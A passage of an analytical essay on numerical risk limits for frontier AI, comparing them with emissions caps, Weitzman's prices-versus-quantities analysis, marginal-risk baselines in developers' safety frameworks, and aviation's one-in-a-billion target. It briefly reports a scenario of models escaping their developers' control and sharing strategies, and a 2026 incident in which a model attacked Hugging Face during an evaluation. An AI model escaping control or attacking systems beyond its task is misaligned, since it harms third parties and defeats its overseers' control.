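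Gillingham and colleagues also regard rebound as mostly a benefit, because people who drive more or cool their homes more get something they value. They make an exception when the extra use severely harms outsiders. Extra use of an AI system has value too, but a catastrophe would fall under this exception.

### How a limit per unit can raise the total

An intensity standard can do worse than fail to restrain growth. In *Greenhouse Gas Reductions under Low Carbon Fuel Standards?*, Holland, Hughes and Knittel (2009) analysed a rule that limits the average carbon emissions per unit of energy across all the fuel a producer sells. For a producer of gasoline and ethanol, the rule is

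(b₁q₁ + b₂q₂) / (q₁ + q₂) ≤ the standard

where q₁ and q₂ are the amounts of energy sold as gasoline and as ethanol, and b₁ and b₂ are the emissions per unit of each. The producer can lower the average by selling less gasoline or more ethanol, and the most profitable response is to do some of both. The rule therefore acts as a tax on gasoline and a subsidy for ethanol, even though ethanol also emits carbon.

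Suppose, using made-up numbers, that gasoline emits 100 per unit and ethanol 80, and a producer sells 100 units of gasoline and 20 of ethanol. Its emissions total 11,600 and average about 96.7 per unit. A regulator then limits average emissions to 95 per unit, which requires at least one unit of ethanol for every three of gasoline. If the producer moves to 84 units of gasoline and 28 of ethanol, total emissions fall to 10,640. If it moves to 96 and 32, it also meets the standard, but total emissions rise to 12,160. The outcome depends on how readily supply and demand for each fuel respond, and a lax standard is more likely to raise total emissions than a strict one.

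Holland and colleagues consider such an increase unlikely in practice. In their simulations of the American fuel market, emissions fell over a broad range of assumptions, in one case by 45 percent for a 10 percent cut in intensity. But the cuts cost between $307 and $2,272 per tonne avoided, compared with $60 to $868 for a cost-effective policy with the same effect on emissions. This is partly because the surest ways to cut emissions, such as driving less, do not help a producer meet the standard. Dividing a producer's emissions by its past output instead of its current output would remove the problem, because past output is fixed and the standard would therefore cap the producer's total emissions.

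The same weakness affects any rule that limits a rate when the concern is the total. Holland and colleagues give the example of schools that must limit the share of pupils who fail an exam, and can do so by entering fewer weak pupils. In South Africa, pass rates for the school-leaving exam rose after 1997 while the number of pupils who passed fell slightly. An AI developer with a limit on dangerous answers per million conversations could comply by adding millions of harmless conversations.

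### Caps in practice

In 1990 the US Congress created a national permit market for power stations' emissions of sulphur dioxide, a major cause of acid rain. The final cap was 8.95 million tons a year, about half of what the stations had emitted in 1980. Trading began in 1995, and by 2010 emissions had fallen to a little over 5 million tons. The cap caused only part of this fall, because cheaper rail transport had made low-sulphur coal affordable in more of the country and later pollution rules required further cuts.

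The EU launched its Emissions Trading System (ETS), a permit market for greenhouse gases, in 2005. iEnergeia's *Η ΕΕ ενισχύει τη σταθερότητα και την προβλεψιμότητα της αγοράς ανθρακούχων εκπομπών* reports that the European Commission credits the ETS with most of the 39 percent fall in the EU's domestic emissions between 1990 and 2024. That attribution is generous, because the market did not exist for the first fifteen of those years and the figure includes emissions it does not cover.

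For much of its history the ETS had far too many permits. The cap had been fixed in advance, so when demand collapsed after the 2008 financial crisis, the price of a permit fell and stayed low for years. The EU held back 900 million permits from auction between 2014 and 2016, according to Clean Energy Wire's *National climate measures and European emission trading*. Simulations in *Towards a more efficient European carbon market* (Silbye and Sørensen, 2018) suggested that even after a further reform in 2018, the surplus might last into the 2050s without more changes. A cap with this much slack does little to restrain anyone, and the same would be true of a risk ceiling set well above the current level of risk.

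A cap that does bind has a drawback known as the waterbed effect, in which emissions cut in one place rise in another. Suppose a country closes a coal plant that emits 5 million tonnes a year. If the cap stays the same, other companies can buy the 5 million permits the plant no longer needs and emit the 5 million tonnes instead. The closure lowers the price of permits but not total emissions. The campaign group Sandbag (2016) objected that this rarely happened while permits were so plentiful. It estimated that companies would use only 2 to 8 percent of the freed permits in the short term, and that nearly all the rest would join the surplus.

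The EU has since changed what happens to that surplus. Since 2019 it has moved permits from planned auctions into a reserve when too many are in circulation. According to BNT's *Еврокомисията предлага първите промени в търговията с емисии в Съюза*, the upper threshold is 1,096 million permits, and the reserve releases 100 million when fewer than 400 million are in circulation. Since 2023 the EU has also cancelled permits in the reserve above a limit, now 400 million. It had cancelled 3.2 billion by the end of 2024, according to WAM's *EU reinforces stability, predictability of its carbon market* (2026).

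Cancelling permits makes some of the emissions savings last. When the coal plant closes, its unused permits add to the surplus, the reserve takes in 24 percent of the surplus each year, and the EU cancels what the reserve cannot hold. If this continued for three years, the EU would cancel about 56 percent of the freed permits, and after five years about 75 percent. Perino (2018), in *New EU ETS Phase 4 rules temporarily puncture waterbed*, argued that the reform had punctured the waterbed only temporarily, because the reserve stops taking in permits once the surplus is small enough. Perino (2019) explained that until then, national climate policies can reduce the EU's total emissions.

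In the north-eastern United States, a carbon market called RGGI adjusts its limit in response to prices instead. Resources' *European Union Reforms Its Carbon Emissions Market* describes how RGGI sets a higher minimum price for about a tenth of its permits, so fewer come onto the market when prices fall. If cutting emissions turns out to be cheap, the limit tightens without a new law. A similar rule for AI would lower the risk ceiling as safeguards improved, and developers could plan for it because they would know the rule in advance.

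The EU's cap also falls every year, by 4.3 percent from 2024 to 2027 and 4.4 percent from 2028. A falling cap protects more against growth than a constant one, but it is also harder to meet, and in 2026 the Commission proposed to relax it. In April it proposed to stop cancelling extra permits and keep them as a buffer. It argued that the old surplus had largely gone and that the rule had achieved its purpose, according to Industriemagazin's *EU-Emissionshandel*. In July it proposed to slow the cap's fall to 3.7 percent a year from 2031 to 2035 and 1.7 percent from 2036 to 2040, and to halve the reserve's intake to 12 percent, according to Xinhua's *EU proposes ETS reform to ease industry's decarbonization burden* (2026).

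Member states agreed their negotiating position on the reserve in September, according to The Brussels Times' *EU makes critical shift on surplus carbon allowances in landmark deal* (2026). By November, Euronews' *EU climate ambitions under threat as carbon market reform is softened* (2026) described the EU's 2040 climate target as at risk. If the EU ends cancellation, permits freed by a closed coal plant could stay in the reserve and return to the market years later, which would largely restore the waterbed effect.

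Other caps have come under similar pressure once they became expensive, and a cap guarantees the total only while politicians are willing to keep it. Holland and colleagues report that RECLAIM, a Californian permit market, almost collapsed during the state's electricity crisis, when critics blamed its rigid limits for high electricity prices.

### Weitzman's case for limiting quantities

A regulator could also put a price on harm, for instance with a tax on each tonne of emissions. Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) is the classic analysis of when a limit works better than a price. A regulator that knew every cost and benefit could get the same result with either, but regulators usually don't know what clean-up will cost companies. A limit makes the amount of clean-up certain but not its cost. Under a tax, companies clean up until removing another tonne would cost more than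 the tax, so the regulator knows the cost of the last tonne removed but can't be sure how much they will clean up in total.

Weitzman compared the two with a formula for the advantage of a price over a limit:

Δ = σ² × (B″ + C″) / (2 × C″²)

Here σ² measures the uncertainty about the cost of the next tonne of clean-up. C″ is how fast that cost rises as companies clean up more, and B″, a negative number, is how fast the benefit of the next tonne falls. If Δ is negative, the limit is better.

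The formula compares two effects of letting the amount of cleanup vary. Under a tax, companies clean up more when it is cheap and less when it is expensive, which saves σ²/(2C″) on average. But the variation also reduces the average benefit by σ² × |B″|/(2C″²), because cleaning up too little loses more than cleaning up too much gains. This loss is larger when the benefit curve bends more sharply.

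For example, let σ² be 100 and C″ be 1. If B″ is −3, Δ is −100, so the limit is better by $100. If B″ is −0.5, Δ is 25, so the tax is better by $25. Weitzman mentions a river that slightly more pollution would make unfit for swimming. Near that point, the benefit of a little more clean-up changes very fast, so a regulator shouldn't rely on a tax to keep the river clean enough.

Critics have pointed out that the regulator need not set a constant tax. *On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation* argues that Weitzman's case for limits depends on that restriction and might not hold against a tax that rises with the amount of harm.

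In Weitzman's formula, the choice between a limit and a price depends on how sharply the harm from each additional unit changes, so the size of a possible AI catastrophe is not in itself a reason to choose a limit. Suppose a catastrophe would kill 10,000 people. Raising its yearly probability from 0.1 to 0.2 percent adds 10 expected deaths a year, and raising it from 0.2 to 0.3 percent adds another 10. Because each increase adds the same harm, B″ is zero and the formula favours a price on risk. Giving extra weight to very large disasters increases the harm from each step equally, so B″ remains zero.

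The condition is easier to meet if the regulator limits capability or use. If a model becomes useful to an untrained attacker only above a certain level of capability, expected harm may jump at that level, much as the river becomes unfit for swimming once pollution passes a certain level. Whether harm from AI systems jumps in this way, and where, is an empirical question.

Some of Weitzman's other results favour a limit. Taxes do better when many producers have independent costs, because a tax shifts the work to whoever can do it most cheaply. This advantage is weaker for frontier AI, since only a few developers build the models and they use broadly similar methods. A limit also does better when clean-up tends to be most expensive when it is most valuable, which may well be true of AI if more capable models are both more dangerous and harder to safeguard. Uncertainty about the harm doesn't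 favour either instrument unless it is linked to uncertainty about the cost, so not knowing how dangerous AI is is not by itself a reason to prefer a ceiling.

A more practical reason to prefer a limit is that a developer cannot pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth, so the threat of liability afterwards deters it less than it should. The regulator could charge for the risk in advance, but it would then need the same risk estimate that a ceiling requires.

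Weitzman's main comparison also leaves out the choice between a ceiling and required safeguards, which he touches on in a footnote about open-pit mines that pollute nearby waterways. Measuring how much pollutant seeps into the ground would be difficult or impossible, while checking that the mine has installed a given technology is fairly easy. AI risk resembles this seepage more than the smoke from a power station because it is also hard to measure.

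### Where the comparison with emissions breaks down

A regulator can measure a chimney's sulphur dioxide emissions and compare the year's total with the company's permits. The probability of a catastrophe cannot be measured this way. A developer with a true risk of 1 in 1,000 a year and one with a true risk of 1 in 100 will both most likely get through the year without a disaster. The regulator therefore has to rely on an estimate, which the developer has an incentive to keep low and which experts may dispute.

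A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate whichever company emits it, so emissions can be added up and companies can trade permits. The total risk from several AI developers depends on how their individual risks are related. If ten developers each pose an independent 0.1 percent risk, the total is about 1 percent. But if the danger comes from a few attackers who need only one suitable model, the total could be close to 0.1 percent however many developers there are. It could exceed 1 percent if attackers can combine models to do what no single model could.

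A waterbed effect can occur even without permits, because an attacker whom one model refuses can turn to another. A developer that strengthens its safeguards may therefore reduce total risk by much less than it estimates. A limit on each developer would not account for this displacement, and a tradable limit would need a common unit for risks as different as a biological attack and a power cut.

A regulator could enforce a cap on a proxy for risk, such as computing power, much as it enforces an emissions limit, but the cap would only loosely limit the risk itself.

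## What a limit counts: each hour, each model, each company or the total

A regulator could cap the yearly risk of every frontier model at 0.1% and call the cap absolute. It would be absolute for each model, but it wouldn't limit the number of models. If each of n models has a probability p of causing a catastrophe in a year, and they fail independently, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

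1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 0.1%, ten models give a chance of just under 1% a year, and a hundred give about 9.5%. A cap of this kind is a *rate limit*, which applies per unit of activity and so lets the total grow with activity. A *total cap* limits the sum over all activity. Koessler and colleagues mention rate limits in older industries, such as those per flight-hour in aviation and per reactor-year in nuclear power, which work like the intensity standard for power stations.

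### Adding up risk over models

Real models don't fail independently. Developers train them in similar ways and protect them with similar safeguards, so one trick may defeat many. Suppose half of each model's 0.1% annual risk comes from a weakness that all ten models share, and the other half from faults of its own. The chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is then about 0.55%, compared with about 1% if the models failed independently. If all the risk came from the shared weakness, the chance would be 0.1%.

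But correlation doesn't change the expected number of failures, which is ten times 0.1%, or 0.01 a year, in all these cases. It makes bad years rarer and worse. With full correlation, all ten models have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in the same year. If ten failures kill ten times as many people as one, the expected death toll doesn't change either. It is lower only if the failures overlap, for example because all ten models would help the same group make the same virus. A regulator that limits only the chance of at least one catastrophe would overlook the difference between one failure and ten, so it would also need a stricter limit on larger disasters.

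Models can also make each other more dangerous. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), gives the example of several models that escape their developers' control and exchange code and strategies. In that case, adding up separate estimates for each model would understate the total risk.

### Splitting a release to fit the limit

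The table compares four ways to apply a limit of 0.1% a year.

| Limit applies to each | What can still grow | How a developer could get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment | Number of products and customer groups | Sell one model through several products and assess each separately |
| Model | Number of models | Replace one general model with several specialised ones |
| Developer | Number of developers | Set up subsidiaries or license the model to partners |
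| Industry | Nothing within the regulator's reach | Move to another country |

Suppose a general model carries a 0.1% risk of a biological attack and a 0.1% risk of a cyberattack on a power grid. Its total risk of about 0.2% exceeds a limit of 0.1% per model. If the developer instead releases a biology model and a coding model, each with one of the two risks, both models comply, but the public still faces a total risk of about 0.2%. Ziosi and colleagues note that any scheme that sorts AI systems into categories encourages this sort of gaming.

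Ordinary product launches also raise the question of what to count. In November 2026, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI gave a few vetted customers access to a model built to find security flaws and work out how to exploit them. On the same day, it opened an older cyber model to all approved customers of the same programme, and it planned to give them the new model within weeks. A limit per deployment might count the first release of the new model separately from the wider one. A limit per model would combine the two releases but leave out the older model, while a limit per developer would include everything. Nothing suggests that OpenAI staged the release to get around a limit, but a regulator would still have to decide how to count it.

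Assessing related models together makes splitting harder. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) mentions that a developer might submit one analysis for a broad category of models instead of a new one for each release. This option is meant to save work, and it would prevent splitting only if the analysis added up the risk of the whole category.

### Which harms, where and when

The total risk a regulator permits also depends on how many types of harm have their own limit. Suppose it caps the risk of AI-enabled mass-casualty attacks at 0.1% a year, then replaces this cap with separate limits for biological, chemical and cyber attacks. If each new limit is also 0.1%, the permitted total rises to about 0.3%. To keep the total at about 0.1%, the regulator could set each limit at 0.033%. Koessler and colleagues report that American regulators merged separate limits for rocket launches,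 replacing three of 30 in a million with one of 100 in a million.

A single limit on all risks combined lets a developer reduce whichever risk is cheapest to reduce, but it requires a common unit. Ziosi and colleagues point out that AI harms range from deaths to discrimination and loss of trust, and that there is no agreed way to combine them. In their safety frameworks, developers mostly assess each risk separately and write little about the total. A developer could therefore stay within each risk's limit while its total risk was several times any single limit.

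Shorter periods require lower limits for the same reason. A limit of 0.1% a year corresponds to about 0.008% a month. A developer can't take back a model's weights after publishing them, so a limit on the first year's risk leaves out the later years in which people can use them. The regulator must also decide where a harm has to occur to count. The American nuclear regulator considers people within 1 mile of a plant for its limit on individual risk, and within 50 miles for its limit on risk to groups. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a limit for AI may need to cover the whole world, because developers sell their services globally.

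A limit on public releases would not cover models being used or tested inside a company. In July 2026, for example, an OpenAI model attacked Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform, while trying to complete a task in an evaluation. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*, OpenAI said afterwards that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. Ziosi and colleagues observe that developers often use their most advanced systems internally first, and that outsiders know little about how they decide to do so.

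OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before it moves to external use. If a regulator set a separate risk limit of 0.1% for each stage, a developer with one model in research, another in internal use and a third in external use could carry a total risk of up to 0.3%.

### What marginal risk measures

Many developers estimate only marginal risk rather than total risk, measuring it against a chosen baseline. Williams and colleagues list possible baselines, including what people can do unaided, the state of the world at some earlier date, the developer's previous model, and a competitor's model.

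One reason to use marginal risk is fairness, since a developer can reasonably object to answering for a danger that exists without its model. Suppose attackers without AI already have a 0.5% chance each year of killing 1,000 people. A 0.1% ceiling on the total risk of such attacks would ban every model, even one that made attacks less likely.

Marginal risk is also easier to measure than absolute risk. Catastrophes are rare, so there is little evidence for estimating their probability, but a tester can compare how far people get on a task with and without a model. In *MARIA*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument about replacing an existing process with an AI system. The right answers are often unavailable because outcomes arrive late or remain unknown, so they propose comparing the new system with the old one instead of measuring the absolute risk of either.

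*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) measures marginal risk against a baseline. It first estimates every step of an attack without language models, using historical frequencies, past cases and expert advice, and then estimates the same steps with language models. The difference is the marginal risk. This works for cyberattacks because they happened before language models existed, but it does not work in the same way for loss of control over an AI system, which has no history without AI.

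Koessler and colleagues generally favour using marginal risk where AI worsens an existing danger, but they want the limit stated in absolute terms, because a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks would kill far more people than a 5 percent rise in deaths from shark attacks. They also warn that the right baseline is often unclear.

### How small additions raise the total

The choice of baseline can decide whether a limit restrains anything. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophic cyberattack was 0.10% before modern AI, each of a developer's releases adds 0.02 percentage points, and a regulator allows a release to add at most 0.03 points to the baseline.

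| Release | Total risk | Added to the previous release | Added to the world before modern AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.12% | 0.02 points | 0.02 points |
| Second | 0.14% | 0.02 points | 0.04 points |
| Third | 0.16% | 0.02 points | 0.06 points |
| Fourth | 0.18% | 0.02 points | 0.08 points |
| Fifth | 0.20% | 0.02 points | 0.10 points |

All five releases comply if each is compared with the developer's previous model, even though the total doubles. If the baseline is the world before modern AI, the second release breaks the limit. A single release that added 0.10 points would break the limit under either baseline, but a developer measured against its previous model can reach the same total by spreading the increase over several releases.

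A percentage limit is worse because the increases compound. If each release may raise total risk by 10 percent, the total can reach 2.6 times its original level after ten releases and 6.7 times after twenty. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* warns of this kind of exponential growth if developers use existing models as the baseline. It calls comparisons between a developer's successive open-weight releases "bad risk management policy".

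Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, make the same distinction between two kinds of baseline. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for example by assuming only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. Alaga and Chen reviewed developers' safety policies and found that developers don't consistently state which baseline they use. They worry that a shift towards post-AI baselines could make every model look safe while the combined risk becomes unacceptable. They recommend that developers state their baseline and prepare to reduce the combined risk before it becomes unacceptable.

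A fixed baseline avoids the drift while keeping the advantages of marginal risk. For example, a regulator could cap the total risk that all AI systems together add to the world of 2023, which is still a marginal risk. Anthropic's current policy uses a fixed baseline for one of its thresholds, the one for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. It compares what a well-resourced team could do with a model to what the team could do with only the best AI models of 2023. But this comparison becomes more speculative every year, as fewer people work without newer tools.

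Comparing a new system with existing ones is less of a problem in industries where the existing ones are already safe. European transport regulation has a principle, known by its French initials GAMAB, that a new system must not be more dangerous than the state of the art. This holds risk steady or lowers it as long as the state of the art is getting safer, but in frontier AI it may be getting more dangerous.

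### Relaxing safeguards when a rival does

By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published frameworks for managing severe AI risks. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models.

Under its May 2025 policy, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent ones, because Anthropic's addition to the risk would then be small. In that case, it promised to acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to act. OpenAI's April 2025 framework has a similar clause with more conditions. OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the other developer has done, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than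 the other developer's.

Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 allows weaker security for a model that is not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security. One factor in Microsoft's framework is how much a model adds to existing tools, including open-weight models. Amazon's compares a model with public research and existing tools, which may or may not include rival models. The Microsoft and Amazon comparisons affect whether a model counts as dangerous, but unlike the clauses of the first three developers, they don't refer to a rival's safeguards.

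Meta's threshold applies only if a catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model". Read literally, this means that if two developers each release a model that would enable the same attack, neither model meets the threshold, because the attack could happen with the other. Williams and colleagues compare this to the case of a worker who gets cancer after working at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause it. Each mine's operator could argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold all five liable.

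Anthropic and OpenAI defend their clauses by arguing that lower safeguards would barely change the total risk once a rival's model is available. For misuse, Williams and colleagues say this holds only if attackers know about the rival's model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. They consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely. For instance, an attacker may know only the more famous model, or lack the computing power to run an open-weight one.

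The number of people harmed by accidents depends on how many use the weaker safeguards. Suppose a rival's chatbot has 1 million users and seriously harms 1 in 100,000 of them, or 10 people. If a developer with 9 million users lowers its safeguards to the same level, the total harmed across both companies rises to 100. Williams and colleagues note that two models, each with a 1 percent risk of loss of control, could double the probability compared with one model, even before counting any interaction between them.

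A developer also has to know what its rival has done. It may overestimate the rival's model because of a flattering press release, or underestimate safeguards that the rival keeps secret, and both mistakes would favour lowering its own safeguards. Even with perfect information, one careless developer can set the standard for everyone else. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the rival helps only a little. If OpenAI's safeguards remove 95% of a 1% risk and the rival's remove 80%, OpenAI could weaken its safeguards until they removed only 81% and still keep the promise, though its residual risk would rise from 0.05% to 0.19%. Only its condition about overall risk, which OpenAI itself would assess, could prevent this.

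Anthropic's 2026 policy drops its commitment, already weakened by the 2025 clause, to bring its models' absolute risk down to acceptable levels whatever other developers do. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could become less safe. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi objected that the company no longer promises to hold back a potentially unsafe model if someone else has released one first.

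Anthropic's argument justifies not pausing better than it justifies weakening a filter, since a developer can usually keep a strong filter and stay at the frontier. The policy partly reflects this, in that Anthropic says it will maintain or improve its current protections against chemical and biological weapons whatever its rivals do. It also commits to follow stricter recommendations if it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same, which works in the opposite direction to the 2025 clause.

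### Who could share out a total

Under an industry-wide cap, developers could no longer excuse their own risk by saying that a rival's exists anyway, because every developer's risk would count towards the same total. Someone would then have to divide that total among developers, and marginal risk gives no obvious way to do it. Suppose ten developers have interchangeable models, and any one of them would give attackers an extra 0.1% chance of success. Because the models are interchangeable, all ten together also add 0.1%. Each developer adds 0.1% compared with a world without AI, which sums to 1%, but adds nothing compared with a world that has the other nine models. The regulator could average each developer's addition over every possible order of release, which game theorists call the Shapley value. Each developer would then be responsible for 0.01%, and the shares would sum to 0.1%.

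The regulator must also decide how much of the cap each developer may use. If ten developers share a 1% cap equally, each gets 0.1%, but an eleventh would cut each share to about 0.09%. The original ten would then have to tighten their safeguards or withdraw models even though their own risk had not changed. Basing shares on past use would protect them but disadvantage newcomers. An auction would avoid both problems but favour the richest companies.

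Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as the most legitimate bodies to set limits on risk. Regulators also have some of the information needed to calculate the total risk, such as intelligence on malicious groups, but developers know more about their models' abilities and use, so neither could calculate it alone. Anthropic recommends that third parties decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and whether the arguments are good enough. It suggests that standards bodies and auditors could begin doing this voluntarily. They could review the arguments without new powers, but they could not make a developer give up part of its share of the permitted risk.

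A national regulator has those powers only over companies within its reach. If five countries each capped the risk from their own developers at 1% a year, and the risks were independent, the combined risk could reach about 4.9% a year. Anthropic wants countries to harmonise their rules to avoid a race to the bottom, but even identical national caps would limit each country's yearly risk rather than the world total. To cap the total, governments would have to agree on a single figure and on each country's share of it.

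## Aviation's one-in-a-billion target and how it is demonstrated

Aircraft regulators have set numerical limits on the probability of disaster for decades. Under American and European rules, a fault in an airliner's systems that would kill several people must be "extremely improbable". Engineers take this to mean a probability on the order of one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour. Manufacturers show they meet this limit largely by calculation, because nobody could test an aircraft long enough to confirm the number.

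### Where the number comes from

The target dates from the certification of Concorde. According to *AC 25.1309-1B* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's current certification guidance, British regulators in the 1960s put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours. They estimated that roughly a tenth of these resulted from the design of aircraft systems, and concluded that hazards from system design should together cause fewer than one severe accident per 10 million flight hours.

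To check this, a manufacturer would have had to analyse every hazard and add up the results, which the regulators came to see as onerous and somewhat impractical. They assumed instead that an aircraft had no more than a hundred possible catastrophic failure conditions, and gave each an equal share:

10⁻⁶ × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

A *failure condition* is a dangerous state of the aircraft, such as the loss of all cockpit displays, whichever parts caused it. The limit applies to each failure condition, not to a single part or to the whole aircraft. An aircraft with a hundred conditions exactly at the limit would have a catastrophic system failure once in 10 million flight hours on average. More conditions at the limit would raise that rate, even though each one would still comply. The rate also excludes accidents from other causes, which made up nine tenths of the original estimate.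 The FAA therefore warns that its probability values are not goals or expectations for the accident rate.

As with any rate limit, the total number of failures can also grow with activity. At 10⁻⁷ per flight hour, airlines that fly 50 million hours a year can expect five catastrophic system failures a year, and ten if they double their flying. The FAA argued in *System Design and Analysis*, a 2022 draft of the current guidance, that properly performed assessments are conservative enough to more than compensate for the growth of the fleet and for the combined risk of different aircraft types. That is a judgement from experience, and the limit itself does not guarantee it.

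The choice of unit can hide risk too. MathPages' *Normalized Average Probability* describes a fault that can occur only early in a flight, with a probability of 10⁻⁸ per flight. Averaged over a ten-hour flight, this is 10⁻⁹ per hour, which just meets the limit. On an aircraft that makes two-hour flights, it is 5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, because the aircraft takes off five times as often for the same number of hours. The FAA's current guidance prevents this dilution by dividing the probability per flight by one hour, however long the flight is. The fault's probability would then be ten times the limit on both aircraft. A limit on AI risk per hour of use could similarly dilute a danger that arises mainly when a developer releases a model.

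### How a manufacturer calculates the probability

The manufacturer begins with a *functional hazard assessment*. Its engineers list what each system does, ask what would happen if the system stopped doing it or did it wrongly, and put each resulting failure condition in a severity class. The table gives the classes and limits in the FAA's 2022 draft but omits conditions with no effect on safety.

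| Class | Typical effect | Highest probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | About 10⁻³ |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to rely on, or one death among the other people on board | About 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ |

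Each step in severity from minor to catastrophic lowers the limit a hundredfold. The severity class also determines how much evidence the manufacturer must produce. For a major condition in a familiar kind of system, a design review and a good service record are usually enough. A catastrophic condition normally requires a detailed analysis that uses numbers as well as engineering judgement.

For that analysis, engineers often draw a *fault tree*. They put the failure condition at the top and work down through the combinations of events that could cause it, until they reach individual parts. They add the probabilities of rare failures if any one of them would be enough, and multiply the probabilities if the failures have to coincide and are independent.

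The probabilities at the bottom of the tree come from data on how often parts fail and how long a failure can go unnoticed. A part that fails once in 100,000 hours has a 10⁻⁵ probability of failing during a one-hour flight. If the failure gives no warning and mechanics check the part only every 100 hours, the probability that it has already failed can reach 10⁻³.

Suppose that two computers can each control an aircraft's rudder, and that losing both would be catastrophic. Each has a probability of 10⁻⁵ of failing during a one-hour flight. If they fail independently, the probability of losing both is

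10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰

which is ten times better than the limit. Now suppose that 1 percent of the first computer's failures come from something that also disables the second, such as a fire in the compartment they share. The probability of losing both this way is 10⁻⁵ × 0.01, or 10⁻⁷. This is a thousand times the calculated figure and a hundred times the limit. To comply, the manufacturer would have to show that fewer than about 1 in 10,000 failures have a shared cause. A third computer in the same compartment would make the calculated figure look far better, at 10⁻¹⁵, but it wouldn't reduce the danger from the fire.

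Manufacturers therefore look for shared causes separately. They inspect each zone of the aircraft for equipment that could damage its neighbours, and they study outside events such as bird strikes, lightning and burst tyres. They also look for mistakes in design, manufacture or maintenance that could affect several supposedly independent parts. This search is mostly qualitative, so the calculated probability depends on a judgement that the engineers have found every important shared cause.

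The FAA also acknowledges that failure rates for parts typically aren't precise enough for accurate estimates, which is one reason it describes its limits as "on the order of" a number. It expects manufacturers to make conservative allowances for this uncertainty. A calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ isn't sufficient if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

### The rule against single failures

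American rules also require that no single failure be catastrophic, however unlikely it is. If one bolt held the tail on, a manufacturer couldn't defend the design by showing that such bolts break once in 100 billion hours. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (1988) explained that evidence that a failure has never occurred "may be extensive, but it can never be enough". It allowed exceptions only where any knowledgeable, experienced person would conclude that the failure would not occur.

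This is a safeguard requirement, and it makes the probability limit easier to check. A manufacturer that relied on a single part would need evidence of a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, which is far too low to observe. With two independent parts, a rate of about 3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour for each is enough, or one failure in about 30,000 hours, which an airline can measure in service. The manufacturer still has to justify by other means its claim that the parts fail independently.

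The FAA also leaves some equipment out of the probability rules. In its 2022 draft, it explained that an evacuation can happen in so many ways that nobody can determine the probability of the relevant failures. The agency found it acceptable to require specific design features or reliability tests for this emergency equipment instead.

### Why testing cannot confirm the target

Suppose a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT). After a test of T hours with no failures, engineers can reject, with 95 percent confidence, any rate that would have given a clean test less than a 5 percent chance. The highest rate they can't reject satisfies

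e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05) / T ≈ 3 / T

Showing that the failure rate λ is below 10⁻⁹ per hour would take about 3 billion hours of operation without a failure. That is roughly 340,000 years on one unit, or 340 years on a thousand units running at once. Ten million hours without a failure, a great deal for one type of aircraft, would only show that the rate is below about 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour.

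The bound also makes much looser limits hard to confirm. A ceiling of 1 in 1,000 a year for an AI system is about 10⁻⁷ an hour, a hundred times higher than aviation's limit for one failure condition. To confirm it from the operating record alone, a regulator would need about 3,000 years without a catastrophe, with no change in the system or its users.

NASA researchers Butler and Finelli showed in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) how badly this limits what engineers can claim about software. They considered a target failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight, which is stricter than 10⁻⁹ per hour. At that rate, one unit would run for an average of about 10 billion hours, or more than 1.1 million years, before failing. Testing 10,000 units at once would still take an average of 114 years to produce one failure, and they noted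 that testers of such expensive systems can rarely afford more than ten units.

They then asked whether engineers could extrapolate from the improvement they see as they fix bugs. In an earlier experiment, six fixes had reduced one program's chance of failing on a given input from 98 percent to less than 0.1 percent. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes. But each remaining bug would be harder to find than the one before, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years of testing. For the other five programs in the experiment, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

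Redundancy doesn't solve this problem for software the way it does for hardware. Suppose three teams write separate versions of a program, and the aircraft follows the majority. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two or more will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. At one run per second, that is a probability of about 10⁻⁸ per hour. Butler and Finelli calculated that without independence, the hourly probability could be anywhere from zero to about 1 in 100.

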